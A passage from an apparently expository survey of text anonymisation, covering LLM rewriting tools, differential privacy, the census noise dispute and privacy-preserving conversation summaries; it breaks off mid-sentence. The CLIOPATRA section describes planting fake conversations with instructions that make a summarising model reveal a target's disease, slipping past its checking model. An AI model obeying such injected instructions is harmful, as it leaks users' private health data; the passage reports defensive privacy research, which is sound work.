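People can judge how fluent an altered text is and how well it preserves meaning, though slowly. In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) asked three people to rate 100 altered biographies from 1 to 5. Microsoft's Azure masking tool scored 3.23 for preserving meaning and 2.09 for fluency, while Staab and colleagues' rewriting loop scored 3.78 and 3.71. A program could identify the subjects' occupations from both sets of texts with about 92% accuracy, so a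 publisher who measured only task accuracy would have missed the difference the raters saw.

### Making utility a goal of the rewriting

With most sanitizers, researchers measure how much useful content was lost only after the text has been sanitized. Yang and colleagues built RUPTA, which accounts for both privacy and usefulness while it rewrites. As in the rewriting loop, one model guesses the personal information and a second model rewrites the clues. When none of the first model's several guesses is right, the second model instead tries to restore useful content without making the personal information guessable again. A score for how well the text supports the person's correct occupation guides this step.

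The number of guesses works like the noise setting in Duncan's example. More guesses make the privacy test harder to pass, so the text becomes safer and usually less useful. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) also traced a curve for text at five levels of strictness and found similar curves with several commercial models.

Yang and colleagues tested RUPTA on celebrity biographies and on Reddit comments. In both cases the useful content was the person's occupation:

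| Method | Biographies: personal information guessed | Biographies: occupation correct | Reddit: personal information guessed | Reddit: occupation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Azure masking | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Rewriting loop | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| RUPTA with GPT-4 | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| RUPTA with Mixtral, an open model | 67.8% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% |

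On the Reddit data, the loop removed most of the evidence about occupation along with everything else. RUPTA with Mixtral gave the same protection and kept about twice as much of that evidence, which suggests that the loop removed more than it needed to.

However, RUPTA was told in advance which fact to preserve, and the researchers then scored it on that fact. This is Karr's problem with narrow measures, since someone who wanted to study the writers' families might find RUPTA's texts no better than the loop's. Keeping the occupation would also be dangerous in the vet's interview, because it is one of the details that could identify her.

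### Masking and rebuilding interviews

A set of interviews may have to serve researchers with many different questions. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* presents AURA, a tool designed to keep such interviews useful while protecting them from search agents. It works in four steps:

1. A search agent tries to identify the interviewee from the original transcript. A model turns the evidence it used into general categories, such as research area or software, and adds them to a standard list of eight traits.
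2. The rewriting loop runs for up to five rounds, or until a model can no longer infer anything on the list. AURA uses this rewrite mainly to find out which phrases needed changing.
3. AURA blanks those phrases in the original transcript and has a model write four sets of replacements. The rest of the transcript stays as it was.
4. A model without web search tries to infer the listed traits from each of the four versions. Other checks count the kinds of detail that are still too specific and estimate how much research content has gone. AURA prefers versions with no more than two overly specific kinds of detail. It then picks the one that leaks least, and considers research content only to break a tie.

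In the vet's interview, the search agent might find a report of the flood in a local newspaper. AURA would then blank the clause about the river and replace it with something vaguer, but could leave the sentence about sitting in the van unchanged.

The researchers tested AURA on the 53 identifiable interviews they had found in Anthropic's file. Three search agents, running on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, attacked the altered transcripts. An attack succeeded if any name or publication the agent returned matched the expert-checked answer.

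To measure utility, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 facts about how they used AI, which human experts had coded under 13 headings. They paired each background fact with each AI fact from the same interview, making 4,758 pairs. A pair counts as preserved only if a model can recover both facts from the altered text. For example, an interview with 4 background facts and 10 AI facts has 40 pairs. If 3 of the background facts and 9 of the AI facts can still be recovered, 27 pairs (67.5%) are preserved.

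The pairs represent questions that connect people's circumstances with what they say, such as whether health researchers trust AI with different tasks than caterers do. Losing one background fact removes every pair that contains it.

### Which methods are worth considering

The table gives the positions on a risk-utility map when the attacker is GPT-5.4-mini, which identified the most people overall. One-shot rewriting means asking a model to anonymise the transcript in a single pass. DP-MLM replaces words at random under a differential privacy limit, ε, and a smaller ε disrupts the text more.

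| Method | Re-identified | Pairs preserved | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 75.5% | 95.6% | One-shot rewriting, detailed instructions |
| One-shot rewriting, detailed instructions | 62.3% | 96.5% | None |
| One-shot rewriting, minimal instructions | 34.0% | 87.0% | None |
| Rewriting loop | 22.6% | 66.3% | Adaptive AURA |
| Adaptive AURA (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 13.2% | 76.1% | None |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 18.9% | 59.3% | Adaptive AURA |
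| DP-MLM, ε = 50 | 9.4% | 51.2% | None |
| DP-MLM, ε = 30 | 0% | 14.1% | None |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0% | 0% | DP-MLM, ε = 30 |

A publisher who would accept up to 20% of these interviewees being re-identified would choose AURA. If the limit were 5%, only DP-MLM at ε = 30 or below would qualify, and at those settings it preserves at most about one pair in seven.

AURA's two main ideas seem to help in different ways. Rebuilding only the blanked phrases kept more content at about the same risk. When AURA used GPT-4.1 and only the eight standard traits, as the loop did, an average of about 11 people remained identifiable with either method across the three attackers. AURA preserved 72.7% of the pairs, compared with 66.3% for the loop. Adding the categories that the search agent had found mainly lowered the risk. With the Qwen model, this cut the number of people GPT-5.4-mini identified from 12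 to 7.

### How far the points could move

Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011) argue in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that such comparisons help agencies think about disclosure but are not a sound basis for acting. The AURA map gives several reasons for caution.

GPT-5.4-mini had no successful attacks against DP-MLM at ε = 30, but with only 53 interviews, the true success rate could still be above the publisher's 5% limit. If it were 5.5%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.945^53 ≈ 0.05).

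The 7 successful attacks against AURA are compatible with a true rate of 5.5% to 25.3%, and the 12 against the loop with a rate of 12.3% to 36.2%. These ranges overlap, so AURA's risk is probably, but not certainly, lower. The Qwen version's utility advantage of 9.8 percentage points is better established, with a range of 2.4 to 17.2, but that version and the loop ran on different models. When both used GPT-4.1, adaptive AURA's advantage fell to 5.6 points, and its range included zero. Presidio and one-shot rewriting with detailed instructions are so close in utility that a publisher should treat them as equal in that respect, but both are clearly much riskier than AURA.

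The sample also contains only the 53 people, out of 1,250, whom the researchers already knew to be identifiable. If nobody else in the file were at risk, Presidio would leave 3.2% of all interviewees exposed and AURA 0.6%. The real figures could be higher, since the agent that found the 53 may have missed people whom another agent would find. The loss of useful content could also differ across the full file, since an interview with few distinctive details may need little alteration. A publisher could preserve more content by reserving the strongest treatment for interviews that fail a search test.

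Changing the attacker moves the points up or down. Presidio's re-identification rate was 49.1% with GPT-5.1, 50.9% with Gemini and 75.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. AURA's was 3.8% with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and 13.2% with GPT-5.4-mini. A stronger model could push all of these rates higher. The ranking of the methods can also change, because no attacker was best against every method. GPT-5.1 identified 17.0% of people after DP-MLM at ε = 50, almost twice as many as GPT-5.4-mini did. With GPT-5.1 as the attacker, AURA dominates DP-MLM at ε = 50, which is then no longer on the frontier.

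The utility scores are uncertain too. The model used to check whether facts survived sometimes rejected ones that were plainly still there. In one case, both versions of a transcript mentioned asking AI for ideas, but the model rejected the fact because the passage did not show a long exchange with the AI.

A text can also preserve the listed facts while adding false ones. Human raters found no false information in 86.9% of AURA's passages, compared with 81.3% for the loop, 68.8% for one-shot rewriting with detailed instructions and 50.0% with minimal instructions. The raters saw only 16 passages from each method other than AURA, but false information in half of the minimal one-shot rewrites is a serious concern, because that method looks attractive on the map. AURA also made such errors, for example changing a statement like "I am nearing the end of my doctoral research" to "I recently finished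 a research project". This kept the fact about using AI but no longer presented the person as a student.

### Who people are and what they say

If the details that identify people were irrelevant to research, a good sanitizer could remove them at almost no cost. The two halves of the utility score show how far that was true of these interviews:

| Method | Background facts preserved | AI facts preserved |
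|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Rewriting loop | 67.4% | 95.9% |
| Adaptive AURA (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 75.0% | 97.5% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 77.1% | 74.9% |

AURA and the loop removed many facts about who the interviewees were but very few about how they used AI. DP-MLM damaged both kinds of fact about equally, because it replaces words without regard to what they contribute. A researcher studying why people check a chatbot's work could use AURA's transcripts with little loss, but one comparing professions or age groups would lose much more. The version of AURA that used GPT-4.1 lost more facts about occupation than about any other part of the interviewees' backgrounds, though it lost a larger share of the facts about age and education.

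*Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) also found that themes survive well. In two sets of qualitative interviews, the themes, their frequency and the sentiment remained more than 94% similar after anonymisation. This similarity does not show whether a researcher could still relate the themes to the speakers' circumstances. Similarly, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer explain that agencies cannot simply delete indirect identifiers such as age and sex from microdata, because analysts often need them.

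Anthropic's interviews are probably a favourable case, because what the speakers discuss is mostly separate from what identifies them. A scientist's opinion of chatbots still makes sense without the name of the experiment. In a life history, the identifying events are often the subject. Someone studying depression among rural vets would need the vet's occupation and the fact that she worked alone, but not the flood in her interview. A historian of floods would need the river, the year and the damage, but not her diagnosis.

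The publisher could prepare a different version for each of them. But if both versions were public, an intruder could match them by their shared sentences and link the flood to the diagnosis again.

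## Can differential privacy give text a guarantee?

A publisher cannot know what other material an intruder will combine with a release, such as a second version of the same interview or something that appears years later. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds regardless of what else the intruder knows or later finds.

### A limit on what one person can change

The definition compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's record. A publishing program M, which must include some randomness, satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

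Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

So no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without them. A smaller ε protects more.

Suppose three people in Aldery take antidepressants, including the invented vet, and an agency adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. Each step away from zero makes a number e^ε times less likely to be drawn. If the agency publishes 5, the noise was +2. Without the vet, the true count would have been 2 and the noise would have had to be +3, which is e^ε times less likely. With ε = 0.5, the published 5 is therefore only 1.65 times as likely with her as without her, so an intruder learns little about her. The noise changes the count by about two on average, which is a large error for a count of 3 but a negligible one for a count of 3,000.

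Under this definition, the budgets of separate releases about the same people add up, so ten tables with ε = 0.5 each have a total budget of 5. Nobody can weaken the limit by processing the published result, with a language model or anything else, unless they go back to the original data.

*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) translates ε into the probability that a respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully rather than falsely. With ε = 8, the respondent may tell the truth 99.97% of the time, which is hardly any protection. With ε = 1, the figure is 73%. Dwork has recommended an ε of 1 or less, but companies have gone much higher. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, 2020) lists values of up to 9 at Google and 14 in a version of Apple's phone software.

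### Noise in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census after its researchers reconstructed records from the 2010 tables. Officials argued that faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made people easier to identify, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

The Bureau left the state populations exact, since they determine how many seats each state has in Congress. It added noise to more detailed counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, down to single blocks. Some noisy counts were negative, and the counts for small areas did not add up to those for larger ones. A second program therefore looked for nearby whole numbers that added up and were not negative.

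The Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the files used to draw voting districts, with a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. This is a very weak guarantee by Dwork's standard, because e^19.61 is more than 300 million. But the total covers many tables at every level of geography, and each count used only a small part of it.

Early tests alarmed many data users, and Alabama sued to stop the system. The case was eventually dropped, and states drew their maps from the noisy data. Critics and statisticians still disagree about who gained. America First Legal, a conservative law group, and its allies argued that the noise favoured cities over rural areas. The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) contrasts this with a National Conference of State Legislatures analysis, which found that the noise tended to raise rural counts and lower urban ones.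 The second program is a likely cause, because it raises small counts when it removes negative numbers and must take the extra people from larger counts.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited noise in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Agencies must prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the order also rules out methods much older than differential privacy. The ONS could not have protected its 2021 census the way it did if it had been subject to this order.

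The department says indiscriminate use of noise undermined confidence in its statistics. It did not respond when reporters asked for examples. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects coarsening to remove so much detail from the 2030 redistricting data that most mapmakers would find them unusable.

Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork and her co-signatories imagine two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling firm. Only North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned. An agency tries to hide each firm's data by publishing only totals for pairs of firms. With invented numbers, the totals might be 32 employees in brewing, 20 in publicly owned firms and 28 in South Bend. Adding the first two totals counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting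 the South Bend total leaves 24, which is twice the North Bend brewery's staff, so it has 12 employees. Noise in the totals would have made this calculation unreliable. Lin and Slavković cite research from 2010 and 2026 that found serious gaps in the protection that suppression gives, too.

The order has already affected other data. In September, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the department about an indefinite delay to the latest results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but much of the preparation would be done by then.

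### Why a document is harder than a count

Both sides of the census dispute are arguing about totals, in which one person makes a small difference. But the vet's interview consists almost entirely of her own contribution, so other people's data can't hide hers.

A stricter form of the definition, called local differential privacy, can still apply to a single document. It treats the document as the whole dataset and requires that any two possible originals produce each result with similar probability. With a small ε, a bus driver's interview would have to be almost as likely as the vet's to produce the published version of hers, so that text could tell readers almost nothing about either person. With a large ε, the text could be informative, but the guarantee would be weak.

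Researchers have tried to avoid this choice by protecting one word at a time.

### Replacing words at random

Word-level methods replace each word with a randomly chosen one, favouring similar words. Some represent words as points in space, with related words close together, then move each point at random and take the nearest word. Others score a list of candidate words and pick one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked.

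Many of these methods also relax the definition. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the limit for two words x and x′ is e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between them. If ε is 10 and "vet" is 0.1 away from "doctor", the limit is e^1, or about 2.7, so a reader can hardly tell which of the two was the original. If "vet" is 1 away from "astronaut", the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. The method hides a word among the words close to it, and two methods with the same ε may protect it very differently.

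A document's budget is the sum of its words' budgets. With ε = 10 for each of 200 words, the total is 2,000. The definition then allows a result to be e^2000 times as likely from one original as from another, a number with 869 digits. No evidence an intruder could gather would come near that limit, so in practice the limit rules nothing out. Meisenbacher and colleagues used budgets of this size. Their restaurant and shop reviews averaged 209 words, and one of their middle settings gave each review a budget of 2,086. To bring the total for 200 words down to 1, a publisher would have to set ε at 0.005 per word, which would make nearly every replacement arbitrary.

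DP-MLM, a 2024 method from the same research group, chooses replacements that suit the sentence. It works through the text as follows:

1. It hides one word in a copy of the sentence and gives a language model both the copy and the original.
2. The model scores every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the gap.
3. The program cuts off scores above or below fixed limits, so that no original text can raise or lower a score by more than a known amount, Δ.
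4. It draws a replacement at random, with the probability of each word proportional to e^(ε × score / 2Δ), and moves on to the next word.

Take the word "river" in the vet's sentence about the flood, and suppose that scores run from 0 to 10, so Δ is 10. "River" scores 10, "water" scores 8 and 50,000 other words score 0. The chances are then:

| ε per word | "river" stays | "water" | Some other word |
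|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| 30 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | Almost never |

The useful range is narrow, because below it the sentence turns into random words and above it the river nearly always stays in. Real scores are less tidy, but a similar effect probably explains why DP-MLM preserved none of the research content at ε = 10 in the AURA test and about half at ε = 50. Even ε = 10 per word adds up to 2,000 over a 200-word passage, so the protection in that test came from the damage to the text rather than the formal limit.

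Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum had argued against such methods in general in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022). They objected that the guarantee weakens as a text gets longer, and that replacing words one for one keeps every sentence the same length and often spoils its grammar. They proposed having a language model paraphrase the whole text, choosing each new word with some randomness. A paraphrase can change a sentence's length and structure, but the privacy budget still grows with every word the model writes.

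### Rebuilding the text from its context

A word-level method treats each word separately, so the unchanged words can reveal the replaced ones. If "river" becomes "piano" but "came through the surgery" and "tide mark" remain, a reader can still guess there was a flood. Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* that an attacker can use such context to recover original words. They tested two methods that draw replacements from lists of candidates, with an older kind of language model as the attacker.

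Meisenbacher and colleagues repeated the idea with newer models and more methods. Their attacker knows which sanitizer the publisher used and has a few similar texts in both original and sanitized form. A model sees these pairs and then tries to restore the target texts. The researchers also trained a classifier to say which of ten people had written each of the reviews, which number about 17,000. Always naming the most prolific reviewer would be right about 17% of the time. These are the results for SanText, a method that replaces only the words it rates as most sensitive, at its strictest setting:

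| Version of the reviews | Author identified, classifier trained on original texts | Author identified, classifier trained on altered texts | Similarity in meaning to the original (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | 1 |
| SanText | 43% | 83% | 0.42 |
| Rebuilt by GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 69% | 0.62 |
| Rebuilt by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 79% | 0.59 |

When the attacker trains a classifier on texts altered by SanText, it identifies authors correctly 83% of the time. Without such training, SanText seems to protect authors well. Both models recovered some of the lost meaning. GPT-4o-mini also made the authors harder to identify, presumably because it replaced traces of their style with its own.

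Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that publishers run the reconstruction themselves and release the rebuilt text, which reads far more naturally. The formal limit is unchanged because the model is not given the original. The advice needs testing on each collection. On posts from a mental health forum, a classifier identified the writer's main concern, such as anxiety or depression, in 65% of the SanText versions but only 52% of those rebuilt by GPT-4o-mini. The rebuilt reviews were also easier to match to their originals by meaning, so this step would not help a publisher worried about an intruder who holds the originals.

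### Publishing artificial documents

Agencies can publish synthetic records instead of real ones, and a publisher can do the same with text. Each person's document then becomes one of many that influence the result.

One approach trains a language model on the private documents. At each step, the training program calculates how each document would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds noise to the total. The publisher then releases text that the model writes. Another approach steers what a model writes without changing the model itself. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model first writes candidate texts without seeing the private ones. For each private document, the program casts one vote for the candidate most like it. It then adds noise to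 the vote counts, and the model writes variations on the winners. After several rounds, the candidates resemble the private collection. This is again a counting problem, because the vet's interview can change a count by only one vote in each round.

The flood the vet describes should then have little chance of appearing in the output, since only her interview mentions it. The guarantee is meant to suppress such details, so the method is useful to a researcher studying typical interviews but not to a historian who wants hers.

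Differential privacy still seriously reduces quality. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) estimates that language models trained with it are about five years behind ordinary ones, and notes that a model with ε = 2 exists. The synthetic patient records that Xin and colleagues tested were safe but did not help answer medical questions. Quality should hold up better for a collection of thousands of documents with common themes than for one whose value lies in unusual cases.

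### One person, many documents

A limit that protects each document may protect a person much less. If a patient has 20 notes in a hospital's file and ε is 2 per note, the limit for the patient is 40. Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, gives a similar example on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, in which each hospital visit has an ε of 7. Three-quarters of patients made one visit, so their limit is also 7, but another 15% made two and have a limit of 14. He suggests reporting such figures alongside the worst case, because most people have better protection than the largest ε implies.

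Google's VaultGemma model, released in 2025 with ε = 2, protects passages of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google warns that the model may still learn a fact that appears in many passages. A person who wrote a long series of forum posts could therefore be exposed, even though each post had a strong guarantee.

A publisher can limit how many documents each person contributes, or add enough noise to cover everything a person wrote. Both require a reliable list of each person's documents, which is easy to make for chatbot accounts but much harder for people who are only mentioned. If eight interviewees in Aldery talk about the vet's father, he appears in eight documents he didn't write. An agency can usually count a person's rows in microdata, but in prose it would first have to find every reference to him, including those that don't name him.

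### When a small ε is not enough

Sanchez, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar (2025) argue in *Understanding Differential Privacy* that even a small ε for each person leaves the risk of disclosure uncertain. An intruder who knows how the data are distributed can adapt the attack, they argue, so the same ε goes with very different levels of risk. They conclude that differential privacy cannot guarantee against disclosure in advance at any ε, and that publishers must test each release.

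Part of the variation follows from the definition itself. For an intruder who already knows everyone else's data, ε limits how far the odds on a fact about the remaining person can move. It does not limit where they end up. With ε = 1, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.7:

| Intruder's confidence before the release | Highest possible confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 73% |
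| 90% | 96% |

A defender can reply that this is all the method guarantees. An intruder who ends up 96% sure would have been 90% sure without the person's data, and the method does not guarantee that it will prevent inferences like the one about Mary the smoker. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* also argues that choosing ε is not an obstacle and that research on machine learning already offers enough guidance.

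The reply answers the charge that the guarantee is empty, but an agency with a legal duty still has to know how likely a release is to identify someone, and ε alone does not give that probability. There is little disagreement on this point for synthetic data. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) recommends testing differentially private data for disclosure like any other synthetic data, and accepts ε as a measure of risk only when it is close to zero. A publisher of synthetic interviews should therefore still test them by having someone play an intruder with a search agent.

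### Secrets about the whole collection

Some publishers also want to hide a fact about the whole collection, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have a certain diagnosis. Differential privacy does little to hide such facts. Its noise shifts individual contributions in both directions and largely cancels out over thousands of documents, so the share in the synthetic text stays close to the real one. Statistical agencies usually publish data to make such figures available, but for a clinic they may be commercially or politically sensitive.

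Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, offer a method for such cases. Deleting every text with the diagnosis would not work, because the ages and symptoms in the remaining texts could still reveal roughly how common it was. QuanText instead changes the secret share and the details that go with it:

1. It uses a public collection of similar texts to learn how attributes such as topic and sentiment occur together, and draws up a set of alternative mixes.
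2. It finds the few mixes closest to the private collection and picks one of them at random.
3. It assigns each private text a new combination of attributes, so that the collection as a whole has the chosen mix and as few texts as possible need to change.
4. A language model rewrites each text to fit, using relevant snippets of the original.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a positive tweet about climate change becomes a negative one that still mentions global warming and clean energy.

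The guarantee limits how much the release improves an intruder's chance of guessing the secret share. If the chance was α before the release, it is at most α × e^η afterwards, where η depends on the settings. With α = 10% and η = 0.69, an intruder would be right at most 20% of the time. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including a known limit on how strongly a text's style depends on its content. Wang and colleagues say this dependence is difficult to estimate in practice, so they also ran known attacks on real datasets. In those tests, QuanText balanced privacy and usefulness better than the other generators they tried.

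A reader could not rely on any single rewritten tweet to reflect its author's opinion. The limit on the secret share also does not protect the authors, because the snippets come from their own words. A snippet from the vet's interview could still mention the flood.

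## When is it safer to release tables or restrict access?

Sanitized and synthetic interviews both give the public text to read. Agencies often publish only totals from their own records instead, or let approved researchers use the records under supervision.

### A table builder for the census

Anyone can build tables online from the 2021 census of England and Wales by choosing an area and a few characteristics. The main danger is differencing, where someone compares two tables to learn something that neither reveals alone. Suppose one table shows 12 disabled people aged 16 to 58 in Aldery, and another shows 11 aged 16 to 57. The extra person must be 58. If the invented vet is the only 58-year-old there, the two tables together reveal that she is disabled.

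The small random changes that the ONS makes to its counts are meant to prevent it. They work as follows:

1. The ONS gives each person's record a random number that never changes.
2. When someone requests a table, the program adds up the numbers of the people in each cell.
3. It looks up this sum and the true count in a prepared list, which determines whether to change the count and by how much.

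The same group of people always produces the same published count, so nobody can average out the noise by repeating a request. Removing one person alters the sum that determines the noise, so the noise added to the smaller group's count may differ.

If noise changes a share r of the cells in each table, it affects a share 1 − (1 − r)² of the differences between two tables. The UK Statistics Authority calculates that changing 13.4% of cells affects 25% of differences. The noise leaves the other three-quarters unchanged, although the ONS changes small counts more often and has already swapped some households between areas.

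The program also blocks tables with very small row or column totals, tables in which nearly everyone falls into one category, and tables with too many empty cells. It applies these rules area by area, so a table of countries of birth may be available for a city but not for Aldery. Counts of one and two can still appear, because a reader cannot tell whether they are true.

A publisher of interviews can make tables too. Someone reads each transcript, records whether the speaker works alone or mentions depression, and publishes only the totals. The flood at the vet's surgery would not appear in them. Reading and recording take people a long time, but a language model can do both for millions of texts.

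### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Suppose the vet tells Claude about the flood and her years of working alone, and asks how to cope with exhaustion. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe what would happen next:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. For the vet, it might write "seeks advice on exhaustion at work".
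2. A program groups answers with similar meanings.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

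Step 3 resembles an agency's minimum count. The other protections depend on models detecting private information, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single step is perfect. When they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

A minimum group size gives little protection if the summary quotes someone. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When a simple program summarised each group by quoting examples, it leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks, but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.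 The deletion rules were written to match the planted strings, so they would probably do worse on a detail like the flood.

### An intruder who joins the group

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack in which an intruder adds fake conversations designed to be grouped with the target's. The fakes bring the group up to the minimum size and contain instructions meant to make the summarising model reveal the target's secret.

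The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The intruder knew each target's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease. When the copy ran on Claude models, the intruder used a cautious version of the attack to name a disease for 17 of the 100 targets, and was right every time. From the known facts alone, the intruder would have guessed about four of those 17 correctly. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, for which Clio's instructions were not designed.

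Larger collections made the attack harder. When the intruder knew five symptoms, they could name a disease for 26 targets among 1,000 other conversations, but for only 2 among 100,000, both correctly.

The model that runs Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries that Annamalai and colleagues gave it, although the intruder had learned a disease from each one. They tested this check separately, having left it out of the main attack. They also made a version of the attack that produced innocent-looking summaries, which a human reviewer might well pass.

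Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) argues that the attack is possible but impractical, because an intruder would not know a study's question or dates in advance and few of the fake conversations would end up in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn those details, and that criminals already use automated accounts on a large scale.

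Anthropic also had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from summaries it was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. This is good evidence about an intruder who only reads the summaries, but the specialists worked on finished results, so the test did not cover an intruder who adds conversations beforehand.

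### Summaries with added noise

Differential privacy can limit the effect of any one conversation, even if a model follows an intruder's instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts the keywords in each group. A model then writes the summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

Differential privacy reduces the detail in the summaries. When Liu and colleagues lowered the total ε from about 17 to about 5, the number of groups fell from roughly 3,700 to 300, and the summaries covered 8% of the topics found without privacy protection, down from 72%. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania with a very weak guarantee, ε = 25. With Claude models, 48% of the intruder's answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio.

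*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) publishes a noisy list of common keywords, has a model turn it into topics, and sorts the conversations into those topics without adding noise to the grouping step. With a small ε, the list gets shorter and the topics broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random. Calliope did better than Urania at strict privacy settings, but running it on a collection of over a million short requests cost about $175, compared with about $40 for Urania.

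Google has used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studies 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making images and reports a total ε of at most 0.04. The size of the collection probably helps, because the same noise matters less in a larger group. However, Urania and Calliope, as tested, protect single conversations, so someone who returns to the same problem every night has weaker protection.

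All these systems require users to trust the company that holds their conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a way to reduce the need for that trust in Google's Recorder app. Phones encrypt the transcripts so that only approved, published code running in sealed hardware can read them. A model running on that hardware sorts each transcript into a category, and only noisy totals leave it. The privacy guarantee, with ε = 1, covers everything one user contributes, but it still depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

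### Questions that summaries can answer

Summaries suit questions about how common something is. In early 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. One group, at Stanford University, found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people giving Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. The researchers could not have estimated that share from a few published transcripts.

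However, the answers can be no more accurate than the model's judgements. Anthropic warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories, including "none", to measure how common something is.

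Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. Adding noise can make this worse. In an example from *SHIP* (2026), a private summary system, a conversation about five subjects was labeled only "programming".

Researchers cannot easily catch such mistakes, because they cannot read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the outside groups first tried their questions on public conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, because people use the two services differently.

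A researcher needs the original words to study how people tell a story, what they avoid saying, or how one event led to another. A summary might report that many vets feel exhausted, but it would omit details such as the van outside the surgery. It would also omit anything that happened to only a few people, so a historian studying the flood would find nothing about it.

Even totals need the same care as a census table. If a publisher reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, readers can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if that figure was withheld. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

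### The Five Safes

For questions that need the original words, a publisher can let selected people read them. Many agencies plan such access with the Five Safes, a framework that British statisticians developed in the early 2000s. It asks five questions, and a weak answer to one can be offset by stronger answers to the others. Anthropic does not describe its pilot in these terms, but its precautions fit them:

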